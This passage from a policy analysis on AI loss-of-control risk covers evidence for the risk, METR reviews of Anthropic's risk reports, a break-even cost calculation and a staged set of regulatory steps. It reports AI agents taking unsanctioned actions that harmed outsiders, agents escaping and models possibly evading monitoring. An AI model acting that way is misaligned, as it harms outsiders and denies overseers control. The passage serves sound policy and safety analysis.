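Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote mainly about people misusing AI. Their objection that restrictions burden companies for harm someone else causes does not fit loss of control, where the developer's own system does the damage, often on the developer's own computers. They also object to governments using emergency powers instead of the normal democratic process, but an act of Congress is the normal process. They list transparency and auditing as areas where they agree with people who are more worried about AI, and complain that the federal government has done nothing concrete about either.

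### How far has the risk been demonstrated?

AI agents can act outside their instructions and harm outsiders. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that incident and the company's own three break-ins partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

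There is no public example of a severe loss of control, in which a model survives beyond its developer's reach or causes a national disaster. The most relevant outside assessment is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

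METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight because METR worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

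This is reassuring about last July's models but much less so about their successors. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much damage, that reassurance no longer holds as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

METR has seen a similar shift in the risk from AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low catastrophic risk of this kind, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In November, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was still low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's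 early warning threshold.

Consistent with this, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found more broadly in February that AI systems were not yet capable enough for loss of control. Gold also quoted Paul Christiano, formerly CAISI's senior technical adviser, as giving a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

Christiano's estimate is about future systems, so it does not contradict METR. It is also not the probability of a catastrophe, because researchers might invent better methods in time, or governments might agree not to build systems that nobody can control. But a company could also apply a good method badly and lose control anyway. Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) combined the two views in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judging most current language models pretty well aligned but remaining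 very worried about future ones.

### What would count as a demonstration?

Proof of the worst case may come only with the catastrophe itself, so Congress would have to accept weaker evidence to act beforehand. Such evidence could include a model completing every step of self-replication in a realistic simulation, or evading a developer's real monitoring for days. It could also include an outside reviewer finding that limited capabilities are no longer a reason to call a model's risk low.

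Even these signs may be hard to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) explains that the company uses fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and that each has shortcomings. In June, METR tried and failed to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*.

The public may also never see the best evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other AI developers. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but not from a government office that can protect trade secrets. If Congress insists on seeing a demonstration first, it should at least give an agency the right to look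 for one.

If-then commitments, which tie a response to a warning sign chosen in advance, are a way to act before everyone agrees about the risk. In IFP's latest version, the warning sign would be a dangerous level of automated AI research. The government would then encourage companies to move people and computing power from that research to safety work, or to new uses of existing AI. IFP thinks concrete thresholds might help people with different forecasts compromise, since someone who doubts that AI will ever reach a threshold loses little by agreeing to it.

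Voluntary commitments are weak because a company can drop them before the warning sign appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's point that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company might need that flexibility if its competitors refuse to stop, which is a good reason to put such commitments in a law that binds every company.

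### A break-even calculation

Even a small chance of a huge loss can justify a modest budget. Suppose CAISI received the $84 million a year that IFP recommends, and that the only benefit was a lower chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion. The office would break even if it reduced the yearly probability of the disaster by its budget divided by the loss:

$84 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.000084, or 0.0084 percentage points

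That is about one chance in 12,000. Whether it is a low bar depends on how large the risk is. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the office has to eliminate about 8% of the risk. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it has to eliminate 84%, which is far more than a small office is likely to achieve.

Settling the question with Christiano's estimate requires further guesses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that current methods fail within ten years, and that one failure in 100 causes a $1 trillion loss. The yearly risk of such a loss would be about 0.02%, and the office would have to prevent 42% of that risk. If one failure in ten caused such a loss, preventing 4.2% would be enough.

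The calculation also leaves out most of the costs that opponents worry about. The table adds some of them, using invented figures.

| Assumption | Reduction in yearly probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| The budget is the only cost | 0.0084 percentage points |
| Companies also spend $2 billion a year on compliance | 0.21 points |
| Delays also cost the public $20 billion a year in lost benefits | 2.2 points |
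| The budget is the only cost, but there is just a one in ten chance that the office works at all | 0.084 points, if it works |
| The budget is the only cost, but the disaster would cost $1 billion | 8.4 points |

Whether the office is worthwhile depends far more on how much it delays products than on its budget. An office that only tests models and collects reports might easily justify its budget, but one that holds back useful products for months would need to prevent a much larger risk. The last row, which uses the FRONTIER Act's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk, shows that the case for the office depends on preventing disasters much larger than the smallest ones the bill covers, or several at once.

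The harm from abuse of power is hard to measure in dollars. If a president had the office punish a disfavored company, the harm could include less competition and less willingness to criticize the government. The office could also make people less safe by approving a dangerous model, because developers and customers might then relax their own precautions.

The calculation also omits considerations that favor the office. A severe loss of control could cost far more than $1 trillion, and no sum of money would compensate for a large number of deaths. The office might prevent smaller incidents too, or help stop criminals from misusing AI. The calculation therefore cannot prove that the office is worth having, and is most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

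### Which steps need the least evidence?

Congress could assign the job in stages, starting with steps that are cheap and easy to reverse.

| Step | Evidence needed | Is there enough now? | Main cost if the risk turns out to be small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a lead agency | A plausible risk that no agency has to manage | Yes | Some staff time |
| Require incident reports | Real escapes that developers could have kept quiet | Yes | Paperwork and possible leaks of trade secrets |
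| Require testing and inspections | Models with dangerous skills, and developers whose own checks have failed | Yes, for the leading developers | Expert staff, computing power and some delay |
| Allow short stop orders | A realistic chance of an emergency too fast for Congress | Probably | Mistaken or political orders |
| Require licenses or pause the whole industry | Strong evidence that a whole class of models is too dangerous | No | Slower progress, less competition and possible gains for rivals |

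Of the steps Congress could take, naming a lead agency requires the least evidence. Congress can do it without deciding how likely a catastrophe is, and the lead agency could hand the job to another agency later. But the lead agency would achieve little without staff, so the law should also give it at least a small budget.

Incident reporting needs only slightly more. OpenAI's agents had already escaped once in May without a public announcement, and nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases there have been. Reports would help outsiders find out. If there were few reports and all the incidents were trivial, Congress would have a good reason to stop there.

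Required testing would cost more, but it would show whether limited capabilities are still keeping the risk low. Congress could limit the tests to the few developers with the most capable models and make the program expire after several years unless lawmakers renewed it, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. An expiry date would also partly address the worry that temporary powers become permanent.

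Congress should distinguish the evidence needed to authorize stop orders from the evidence needed to issue one. Congress could authorize an agency to issue them without knowing which model will need to be stopped. The agency would then need specific evidence about a particular model, such as an escape or unexplained access to its own weights, before ordering a pause of a few days. A longer order would require stronger evidence and a judge's review.

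Licensing is different because it restricts every covered developer before any has done anything wrong. To justify it, Congress would need evidence that the danger is common to a class of models and that testing, reporting and short stop orders cannot control it. Test results and incident reports from the earlier stages would be the best evidence.
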